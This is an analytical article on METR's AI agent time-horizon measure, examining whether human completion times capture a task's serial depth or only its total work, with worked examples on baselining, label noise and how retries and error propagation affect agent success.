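# Does human completion time on AI agent benchmarks track serial depth?

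## Time horizons, total work and serial depth

A time horizon is a measure of what an AI agent can do, stated in human working time. An agent here means a language model together with the software (the scaffold) that lets it run commands, edit files and read the results. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the agent on the same tasks, and look for the human completion time at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. If that is two hours, the agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, brought the measure into wide use with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper traced time horizons from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of early 2025, and extrapolated the trend to the point where an agent could handle a task that takes a person a month.

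Human completion time doesn't separate total work from serial depth. In one hypothetical task, a programmer has to fix 96 unrelated faults in 96 separate programs, and each fix takes five minutes. In another, the programmer has to make 96 deductions that also take five minutes each, but each one depends on the answer to the one before. One person needs eight hours for either task. A team of 96 could fix all the faults in five minutes but would still need eight hours for the deductions. A benchmark that labels tasks by human completion time would label both as eight-hour tasks.

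METR would not accept the list of faults as an eight-hour task. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as coherent units of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Under this rule, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the list of faults is a five-minute task done 96 times. A task that meets the rule can still contain hours of work that several people could share. The typical long task METR describes is close to the chain of deductions. In it, someone debugs a complex system, and each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to a person who knows what has already failed. No published horizon comes with a measure of how closely the tasks in the suite match that description.

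### Total work, serial depth and width

Three quantities describe the difference between the two invented tasks precisely. **Total work** is the sum of the human time needed for every step of a task. **Serial depth** is the human time needed for the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. **Width** is total work divided by serial depth, and it measures how much of a task people could do side by side. Computer scientists call the first two quantities work and span when they analyze parallel programs.

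In a more ordinary task, a programmer has to write a tool that imports customer records from seven suppliers, each with its own file layout.

| Step | Human time | Cannot start until |
|---|---|---|
| Settle a common record format | 30 minutes | (can start at once) |
| Write seven importers, one per supplier | 1 hour each | the format exists |
| Join the importers and test the whole | 30 minutes | all seven importers work |

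Total work is 0.5 + 7 + 0.5 = 8 hours. The longest chain runs from the format through any one importer to the final test, so the serial depth is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 hours. The width is 8 / 2 = 4.

Width is an average over the whole task, so four people would need more than two hours here even though the width is four. They would wait half an hour for the format, write four importers in the next hour and three in the hour after that, and then join them, for three hours in all. Finishing in two hours takes seven people. In general, a team of n people needs at least the total work divided by n or the serial depth, whichever is longer.

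| Task | Total work | Serial depth | Width | One person | Four people | 96 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of faults | 8 h | 5 min | 96 | 8 h | 2 h | 5 min |
| Supplier tool | 8 h | 2 h | 4 | 8 h | 3 h | 2 h |
| Chain of deductions | 8 h | 8 h | 1 | 8 h | 8 h | 8 h |

A human baseline, which is a timed attempt at a benchmark task by a skilled person, records the time in the column for one person. Someone working alone takes the steps one after another whether or not they depend on each other, so their completion time measures total work and does not reflect serial depth.

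Serial depth is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because it depends on how someone does the task. Suppose a person hunting for a bug has five possible explanations and tests them one at a time, taking 20 minutes each. Done this way, the task has a depth of up to 100 minutes. But no test needs another's result, so five people could run them all at once, which reduces the depth to 20 minutes. The team may also do more total work than the lone person, who stops at the right explanation. Anyone who rates tasks for depth has to decide whether to count the sequence one person follows or the shorter one possible with parallel work.

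Two other properties are easy to confuse with depth. **Coupling** is how far a choice made in one part of a task constrains the other parts. The seven importers can be written in parallel, but if the programmer handling the third supplier decides to store dates in a new way, the other six importers are wrong. That decision raises the coupling and leaves the dependency graph just as wide. **Required state** is the information a worker must remember or look up to take the next step correctly. Suppose a clerk follows a trail of files through an archive, where each file gives the shelf number of the next. This task is as deep as a task can be, because the clerk can't fetch a file before reading the one that points to it, but the clerk only has to remember one shelf number. METR's debugging example is also deep, but there the worker has to remember the whole history of failed fixes. If agents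 do badly on long tasks, the cause could be depth, coupling, required state or some combination, and human completion time doesn't measure any of them separately.

### How METR computes a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three suites. Of these, 97 are software tasks from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are machine-learning research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours. The other 66 are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single-step items of between one and 30 seconds, which the team added so that they could measure models from before 2023. In the easiest items, the agent picks which of four file names is a shell script (three seconds). In longer tasks, it fixes a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) or works out from examples how to convert one data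 format into another and writes a script for it (56 minutes). One of the eight-hour tasks is to rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies to run on a graphics processor, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up. METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, follows the same method with more tasks.

Each SWAA item is a single step, so its serial depth equals its total work and its width is one. We can't infer the depth or width of HCAST or RE-Bench tasks from the design of those benchmarks.

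Each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's current procedure. METR scores each run as a success or failure. Many tasks are already pass-or-fail, and for tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a threshold at human level. On HCAST this is the target score that the human baseliners were aiming at, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful baseline times, where METR has them.

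With these in hand, METR fits one curve per agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds on a task, t is the human time for that task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the agent's slope. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the agent's successes and failures as closely as possible. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the human time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

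With natural logarithms, the same formula gives the agent's odds of success, p/(1 − p), as (h/t)^β. Each doubling of human time multiplies the odds by 2^(−β). A slope of 1 halves the odds at each doubling, and with a smaller slope the odds fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

For example, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, has a fitted h of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons, the human times at which agents succeed four times in five, are roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. Odds at 80% are 4 to 1, so (h/t)^β = 4 with h/t = 5, which gives a slope of about 0.86. With that slope, the formula predicts that o3 succeeds on about 90% of attempts at a nine-minute task, 64% at a 56-minute task and 22% at an eight-hour one. These percentages are derived from the published horizon and a rounded ratio, not observed success rates. The eight-hour figure is the same for the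 supplier tool and the chain of deductions because t is the formula's only task-specific input.

An agent can finish some tasks longer than its time horizon. The o3 agent, with a horizon of 110 minutes, completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Summaries sometimes wrongly describe the horizon as the longest task an agent can finish. *METR Time Horizons*, a reference page by the research institute Epoch AI, opens with that description but then sets out the logistic fit correctly. METR also stresses that the horizon does not measure how long an agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

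### Where measured horizons stand

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's explanatory notes give about two hours and 17 minutes, while Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives three hours from the later chart. Most of the gap probably arises because the suite was enlarged, since a horizon depends on the tasks as well as the agent. Lee reports about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

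That interval covers a thirteenfold range. METR computes intervals by redrawing its data thousands of times, sampling task families, then tasks, then individual runs, and refitting the curve each time. Estimating h precisely requires both tasks that the agent mostly fails and tasks that it mostly completes. By early 2026 the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it introduced the suite. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The intervals are, if anything, too narrow, because METR treats the human time of each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found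 that the intervals widened by 14%.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assesses public models on work relevant to AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The most specific horizon in the press coverage comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information and reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At 40 hours, that is more than three times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, but it is a round number with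 no interval, and it lies within that model's interval of 5 to 66 hours.

Time horizons are far shorter on work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on its staff's use of agents, estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through the middle of those two ranges crosses 50% at a little over two hours (derived). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success. He reads about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview off METR's chart, against about nine minutes on real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Company tasks differ from METR's in almost every respect, including who estimated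 the human time, so the gap alone is not evidence about serial depth. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### The question in testable form

Human time predicts agent success. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in average success across tasks. But their tasks run from one second to 30 hours, a factor of more than 100,000, and over a range that wide even a crude measure of difficulty would correlate strongly with success. Human time explains less among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than human time separates the tasks that GPT-5 always solves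 from those it never does.

Serial depth is one candidate, and a small extension of METR's formula would test it:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t) + γ log(D/t)

D is the serial depth of the task and t, as before, its human time, taken as total work. The ratio D/t is the share of the work that lies on the longest chain. It is 1 for the chain of deductions and one quarter for the supplier tool. The new coefficient γ measures how much that share matters at equal human time. If γ is zero, two tasks of the same length are equally hard for the agent whatever their shape, so ignoring depth loses nothing. A negative γ means that agents find deep tasks harder than wide ones of the same length, and h is then the horizon on purely serial work. The size of γ relative to β determines how much task shape distorts the measured horizon. For example, with an invented ratio of γ = −0.5β, the formula gives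 a suite made up entirely of tasks with a width of four a horizon twice as long as that of a suite of pure chains.

A nonzero γ would not by itself change the growth rate of time horizons. If short and long tasks had the same share of deep work, every agent's horizon would shift by a similar factor, as long as the ratio of γ to β stayed constant. The growth rate could change if the share varies with task length, because agents with longer horizons would then face a different kind of work from earlier agents. At the short end of METR's scale the share is 1 by construction, because SWAA items have a single step, and for longer tasks it can only be 1 or lower. Kwa and colleagues observed a jump in success rates at the one-minute boundary between SWAA and HCAST, but the two suites differ in many ways besides this share, and nobody has published the depth of the HCAST tasks above that boundary.

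## What a human completion time measures

A horizon can reflect a task's depth or width only if the task's human completion time reflects it. METR sets that time in four ways. The counts below are for the 2025 suite.

| Tasks | How METR sets the human time |
|---|---|
| 66 SWAA items | METR employees answer in a web app, and the timer stops when they choose an answer |
| 76 HCAST tasks | Outside contractors attempt the task, and METR averages the successful times |
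| 21 HCAST tasks | Researchers estimate the time |
| 7 RE-Bench tasks | METR assigns eight hours to each |

For 28 of the 170 tasks, the label is not the time people took to finish. The SWAA items have their own web app because METR's usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which would make up most of the recorded time for a two-second item.

### Who the contractors are and how METR pays them

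The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating. They can use the internet but not language models, according to METR's recruiting notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*. They can take a break at any time, and the clock stops while they do. Kwa and colleagues count 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR recruited the contractors mainly through its employees' professional contacts and got only about three successful attempts per task.

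The notice offers $100 an hour plus two bonuses. Anyone who completes the task gets $50 times the average number of hours the baseliners took, and the fastest person to complete it also gets $100 times that average. If the average is four hours, the completion bonus is $200 and the speed bonus is $400.

Witkin argues that the recorded times are too long because hourly pay rewards people for going slowly and most of them have little hope of the speed bonus. On the four-hour task, an extra hour earns $100 and puts $400 at risk, so slowing down pays only if it lowers the person's chance of being fastest by less than a quarter (derived, ignoring the small effect on the average). Someone who doesn't expect to be fastest has no such reason to hurry, but could also spend the hour on another task at the same rate, with new bonuses to win. Kwa and colleagues worried about this second incentive, writing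 that the scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. No published comparison of pay schemes shows how large either effect is.

### Failures, averages and estimates

METR drops failed attempts because using them properly would take many more attempts per task, and because Kwa and colleagues judged that a large share of failures had causes that don't apply to AI agents, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. They acknowledge that dropping them biases the labels downward, especially for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed.

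*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an extreme example in which one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100 hours, with every duration in each range equally likely. Contractors mostly stop at around eight hours. Among those who finish by then, the times for both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight hours, so both get a label of about four hours. Without the cutoff, the geometric means would be about 5 hours and 39 hours (derived).

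The failures also lower the time horizon measured for the humans themselves. When Kwa and colleagues ran the contractors' results through the method they use for agents, they got a time horizon of about an hour and a half, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They think this figure is artificially low because of the incentive to quit. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with the success rate that people achieved at each task length, instead of with a fixed rate of 50% or 80%.

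METR chose the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal and one very slow person would dominate the arithmetic mean. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the arithmetic mean is five. In a METR post on the limits of the metric, Thomas Kwa estimates that switching to the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%.

RE-Bench, by contrast, gave its human baseliners eight hours to get the best score they could and let them use AI tools. The eight hours are therefore a time budget. Someone who had done all the useful work after five hours would have kept trying to improve the score until time ran out, and the label would be eight hours whether the experiments formed a chain or were independent.

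For the 21 HCAST tasks without a usable baseline, researchers estimated the time from informal test runs and from similar tasks that had baselines. The HCAST contributor says the estimate for one task relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester whom the contributor had recruited, and METR paid both of them more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor vouches for the playtester's honesty, but points out that METR's dataset lists 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard one. When the contributor refitted the trend without the estimated tasks, the result hardly changed.

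Estimates matter more in the current suite, where only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have measured human times (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. Noise probably inflates the longest labels, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Excluding failed attempts lowers long labels, and no one has measured which effect is larger.

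Noise on this scale would distort a test of whether depth matters. Suppose that depth makes no difference to agents, and that raters judge the depth D of each task without looking at its human time t. When t is too high by chance, D/t is too low and the agent does better than t predicts. A regression would therefore find a negative γ even though the true value is zero (derived). More baselines per task would reduce the bias. Time labels that are often wrong by a factor of three also make it hard to tell a task with a width of three from a task with a width of one.

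### Instructions, recall and context

Even an accurately measured completion time includes time that has little to do with solving the problem. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding. The team calls this a small survey and doesn't report how these shares vary on longer tasks.

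Reading the instructions has to come first, so it is part of the longest chain in any task. Suppose a ten-minute task consists of five minutes of reading instructions followed by five independent one-minute jobs. The jobs alone have a width of five, but the whole task has a depth of six minutes and a width of 10/6, or about 1.7. Five minutes of instructions would barely change the width of an eight-hour task, so this overhead alone can make short tasks look more serial than long ones.

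Agents mostly avoid the time people spend on recall. METR says agents finish tasks several times faster than people partly because they need to look up fewer things. If people spend a quarter of a task's labeled completion time looking things up, the label overstates how much of the task remains for an agent that already knows them.

Kwa and colleagues tested more directly how much a worker's knowledge matters. They took five issues from one of METR's own code repositories, split one in two, and compared the maintainers' completion times with those of outside contractors. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's proposed change, from 0 (wrong approach) to 1 (ready to merge).

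| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a step in the data pipeline stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| 8: the resampling code does not reweight runs | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 9-2: one half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| 11: add simple comments to ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

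The other two pieces of work took maintainers 20 minutes and 235 minutes, and have no contractor times. The sample is tiny, and the contractor on issue 9-2 worked on a slightly different version. The contractor on issue 8 hadn't produced a change that the maintainers would accept, so the real ratio of contractor time to maintainer time for that issue is probably higher.

The finished change is the same whoever makes it. The main difference is that the maintainers already know much of what they need to make it. They remember earlier bugs, know their way around the code, and can tell whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. The contractors had to ask what DVC was (a tool the repository uses to run its data pipeline) and what bootstrapping meant. Some of the time gap may come from differences in skill or from setting up an unfamiliar environment, and the study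 doesn't separate these causes.

Required state can also cancel out width. Issue 11 looks very wide because ten people could each comment one file. That would work well for maintainers, who need about 30 seconds per file. But if the contractor wrote at the same speed and spent the other 88 minutes learning the code, ten contractors with one file each would all have to do all of that learning, and each would need 88.5 minutes. Together they would finish less than five minutes sooner than one contractor, after nearly 15 hours of combined work. These figures come from the measured times and the untested assumption about learning. If that assumption holds, the task is wide for people who know the code but close to serial for people who don't.

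Witkin reads the ratios of 5 to 18 as strong evidence that METR's human times are inflated, which makes agents look more capable than they are. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* proposes comparing agents with people who know the codebase, on tasks that need that knowledge, because such people do most software work.

METR doesn't claim to measure such people. *Bounty*, its call for task submissions, asks how long a coding task would take a decent engineer who doesn't know the codebase, and METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. METR designed most HCAST tasks to need little context, whereas the repository issues were ordinary work, so the ratios shouldn't be applied to the HCAST labels. The agents' results on the same issues also fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Still, the study shows that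 a label depends on both the task and the kind of worker, and timing a different kind of worker could change it by more than a factor of ten.

### Why the clock cannot show dependence

The time one person takes to finish a task is the sum of the times for its steps, and any order that respects the dependencies gives the same sum. METR's screen recordings also show the order of the steps, but not which steps depended on which. If a programmer writes the importer for supplier A before the one for supplier B, the recording shows the same order whether B's importer reuses A's code or is unrelated to it.

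Timing a team would help. Let T₁ be the time for one person and Tₙ the time for a team of n. If nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start, a standard bound from the theory of parallel scheduling puts the serial depth D in this range:

(Tₙ − T₁/n) / (1 − 1/n) ≤ D ≤ Tₙ

For the supplier tool, one person needs eight hours and four people need three. These times put the serial depth between (3 − 2)/0.75, or about 1.3 hours, and 3 hours. The true depth is 2 hours. From the solo time alone, we would know only that the depth is at most eight hours. A real team would also spend time explaining things to each other, which would make the task look deeper than it is. METR times people working alone, so its baselines give only an upper limit on depth.

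The argument so far assumes that each step takes a fixed amount of time, regardless of the steps around it. In practice, people's time on a step depends on its context, so a task's structure could affect how long they take to complete it. No published study measures these effects in METR's baselines, so what follows is conjecture, and the example numbers are invented.

Dependent work may take longer because later steps rely on earlier mistakes. If people get 2% of steps wrong, they make about two mistakes in either the list of 96 faults or the chain of 96 deductions. Each step takes five minutes. On the list, people redo only the wrong steps, which adds about ten minutes in total. In the chain, if they notice a mistake only after ten steps and have to redo all ten, the mistakes add about 96 minutes and raise the label from 8 hours to about 9.6. Keeping a long history in mind could slow people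 down further. If this happens often, human time already includes a penalty for depth, and the γ in the extended formula would capture only the difficulty agents have beyond that penalty.

METR's rules could have the opposite effect. Someone stuck in a chain of deductions can't work on anything else, while someone stuck on one of 96 faults can fix the other 95. If people give up on deep tasks more often, and METR keeps only the successes, the labels for deep tasks will reflect the people who happened to find the solution quickly. People can also think about a hard problem during a break, when the clock is off.

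In a wide task, a person with a computer doesn't have to repeat steps by hand. In METR's 56-minute data-conversion task, once the person has written the script, converting ten thousand records takes hardly more human time than converting ten. The completion time therefore measures how long it takes to understand the rules and write the script, and barely depends on the number of records.

Copying has a similar effect on work that people can't fully automate. In the supplier tool, if the first importer takes an hour and the programmer then adapts it for the other six suppliers in 20 minutes each, all seven importers take three hours.

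| | Each importer from scratch | Six importers adapted from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | 8 h | 4 h |
| Serial depth | 2 h | 2 h 20 min |
| Width | 4 | 1.7 |

The programmer has halved the total work by making the other importers depend on the first one. The task is now shorter and more serial, and the finished tool is the same. If skilled people routinely do this, repetitive wide tasks get short labels, and tasks with long labels are more likely to be the ones that nobody could compress. METR's long tasks would then be deeper than a simple count of their parts suggests. Issue 11 shows a limit to this, because a script can paste the same comment into ten files, but a useful comment depends on what each file does.

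### What METR's researchers intend to measure

Kwa's post defines the time horizon of AIs as "the amount of serial human labor they can replace with a 50% success rate". By the definitions used here, this quantity is total work, not serial depth. "Serial" in Kwa's definition means that one person works hour after hour, whereas serial depth is a property of the task and stays the same however many people work on it. For example, the 96 separate faults take one person eight hours of serial labor, but their serial depth is five minutes.

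METR's rule against tasks that people can trivially split brings labor and depth closer together but doesn't make them equal. The supplier tool isn't a bundle of separate tasks, yet its depth is only a quarter of its total work. Kwa also points out that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. The difference between labor and depth matters in practice for collaborative projects, because depth limits how much time a larger team can save. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* adds that real-world tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate, which is closer to what this reference calls coupling.

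David Rein, a co-author of the 2025 paper, described a different aim in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, was worried about timing only the people who can do a task. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes most people a couple of minutes. Solving a separable differential equation takes about as long for people who know how, but in some sense it is much harder. Filan asked whether this method compresses the range of difficulty.

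Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. AI systems already answer science questions that few people can, but they still fail at ordinary errands, so he wanted a measure of something closer to agency. He offered the number of actions a task requires as one intuition. He called it "problematic and mushy" and hard to put into practice, but he expects human time to correlate with it.

The number of actions also measures total work. The list of faults and the chain of deductions both have 96 steps, so counting actions doesn't distinguish them any better than completion time does. The count also depends on what is treated as one action. If running a script over ten thousand records is one action, the count leaves out repetitive width, just as human time does.

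Rein gave the example of finding two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. He described this task as more "expertise-heavy" than "serial action-heavy". The solver has to know which published attack on the original MD5 is relevant, understand the algorithm, and adapt the attack. Rein thought METR had estimated the task's length instead of timing anyone.

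A specialist who already knows the right attack could skip much of the search, as the maintainers could on the repository issues, so the task might be short and shallow for them. Someone without that background might read several papers, try an attack that fails, and go back to the literature, which would make the task long and deep. Hiring people with relevant experience was meant to remove this difference from the labels. It seems to have worked only in part, since even experienced baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time in the recordings recovering things they needed to know.

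## How width and depth change an agent's chance of success

Suppose a task needs n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step fails the task. If errors are independent and the agent never catches one, it succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

This formula, like human completion time, does not depend on the order of the steps. The agent has the same 37% chance of completing 100 unrelated repairs as 100 deductions that each use the result of the last. Depth can change the chance of success only if one of the formula's assumptions fails. The agent may catch some errors, the task may tolerate some, one error may cause others, or later steps may be harder because there is more to remember. The percentages in the next three parts are calculated from invented error rates, except where a named source measured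 them.

### Checks and retries

In the wide task, suppose the agent checks each repair right after making it, catches 90% of the wrong ones, and retries each of those once. The chance that a repair ends up right rises from 99% to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 99.89%, and the chance that all 100 are right rises to about 90%. In the chain, suppose errors show up only when a grader marks the final answer. The agent can't act on them, so its chance of success stays at 37%.

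This difference comes from when the agent finds its errors. A deep task can have a check at every step, as when a programmer tests each stage of a program before starting the next. The same arithmetic then gives 90%. Depth matters more when the agent finds an error late. If it learns at the end that repair 30 was wrong, it redoes only that repair, but if deduction 30 was wrong, it has to redo 71 deductions and can make a new mistake in any of them.

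The table assumes that the agent notices 90% of wrong results and that a check at the end of the chain also points to the first wrong step.

| How the agent deals with errors | Chance of success | Steps redone, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Either task: never notices them | 37% | 0 |
| Wide task: redoes each wrong step it notices, once | 90% | 0.9 |
| Chain: redoes everything from the first wrong step, once | 70% | 34 |
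| Chain: does the same as often as necessary | 90% | 44 |

With unlimited retries, the agent is as likely to succeed on the chain as on the wide task, but it does about 44 extra steps instead of one. How much this hurts depends on the agent's budget. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), agents on METR's own suite got enough computing power for their performance to level off. Redone steps therefore probably hurt agents less on that benchmark than in a job with a tight budget.

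Agents have become better at using the errors they see. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and sorted them by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from 2023, but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later o1. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. The two samples come from different tasks, since o1 failed on harder ones. The agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback, the same condition that keeps the chain's chance of success at 37%.

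### Parallel attempts

An agent can also make several attempts and keep the best one. With two attempts at every step and a perfect way to pick the right one, a step goes wrong only when both attempts do, once in 10,000 steps. The agent then gets all 100 steps right 99% of the time. Two attempts at the whole task take the same amount of work but raise success only from 37% to 60%, because all 100 steps have to go right in the same attempt. An agent can retry individual steps on any task whose parts it can judge separately. In a chain of deductions, it has to recognize a wrong one before building on it.

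Both calculations assume that repeated attempts are independent, but METR's data suggest that they often aren't. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. If success depended only on the agent and the task's human time, the agent should have succeeded every time or failed every time in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. It did so in 83%. An agent that fails a task once is therefore likely to fail it again, and retrying the whole task helps less than the independent calculation suggests. Picking the best of several attempts helps when the agent makes occasional mistakes, but not when it cannot do the task.

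### Errors that spread and state that builds up

Some tasks tolerate a few mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps and needs at least 97 correct steps to pass. If each mistake affects only its own step, the agent passes 98% of the time. If every step after a mistake is also wrong, as in a calculation that carries a wrong number forward, the agent passes only if it gets through the first 97 steps without a mistake, which happens 38% of the time.

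Some METR tasks with continuous scores can tolerate errors in this way because their pass marks are set at human level. But an error in one part of a wide task can still affect the other parts. In the supplier tool, one wrong decision about dates would affect every importer.

How far errors spread also depends on the model. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports the step-by-step accuracy of language models that were given the knowledge and plan they needed. In models that answer without first reasoning in text, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps. When Qwen3, an open-weight model, reasoned first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. If this result carries over to agents, depth may reduce the chance of success less for newer models than it did for older ones.

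An agent's error rate can rise as it accumulates history to keep track of, even if no step goes wrong. Suppose the rate starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with every step. Over 100 steps it averages about 1%, and the agent succeeds 36% of the time, nearly the same as with a constant 1% error rate. Over 200 steps the agent succeeds about 5% of the time, compared with 13% at the constant rate. If the task splits into pieces that the agent can start without the earlier history, its error rate stays at 0.5%, and it succeeds on 61% of 100-step tasks and 37% of 200-step tasks.

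*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that web-browsing agents succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10% of the time when the same task came inside a longer interaction history. The information they needed was still available, but they mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops. The task had no more dependent steps, so the lower success rate came from the long history, not from depth. Deep tasks often create long histories because the agent can't discard what later steps will need, but a careless agent can fill its history just as easily with the details of a wide task.

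### A constant failure rate per human minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the step model to METR's data. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in the time a human would take. Its chance of finishing a task of human time t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the agent's half-life, the human time at which it succeeds half the time. The half-life is therefore the same quantity as the 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

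In this model, the chance of success doesn't depend on the size of the steps a task is divided into. A 60-minute task has the same chance of success whether it is treated as one piece, six ten-minute pieces, or a 20-minute piece followed by 40 one-minute pieces. Ord fitted this one-parameter curve to several of METR's agents and judged that it matched the data about as well as METR's two-parameter curve, but he hadn't done a formal statistical comparison and called the results suggestive.

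Ord also argued that the good fit is indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, all of which the agent must complete, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The equation supports only part of that interpretation, because the exponential curve is the same whether an agent has to complete 100 independent subtasks or 100 dependent ones. The chances multiply either way. Since t in Ord's formula is total work, even a perfect fit would be compatible with a suite of entirely wide tasks.

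The curve also stays exponential if the agent recovers from each error immediately, but its half-life is longer. With 99% success per step and no checks, the half-life is 69 steps. With the earlier check that catches 90% of errors and one retry, it is about 636 steps, or nine times as long. If checks are easier to get in wide tasks, the same agent will have a much longer half-life on them than on deep ones.

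### Why 80% horizons are so short

In Ord's model, setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t/H = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. Ord had looked at one agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, and considered this ratio of about four close enough to the prediction given the noise.

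METR doesn't measure the 50% and 80% horizons separately, however. It reads both off one fitted curve with slope β, on which their ratio is always 4^(1/β), so ratios of four to six are equivalent to slopes of 1.0 to 0.77. METR (2026) points out in its note on the metric's limitations that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent has improved on harder tasks, which flattens the whole curve. METR's curve would also slightly misdescribe an agent with a constant failure rate. Such an agent's success rate follows an exponential with a slope of about 1.4 near the 50% point, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7 on METR's curve (derived). The gap to explain is therefore a little wider than the one between 3.1 and four to six.

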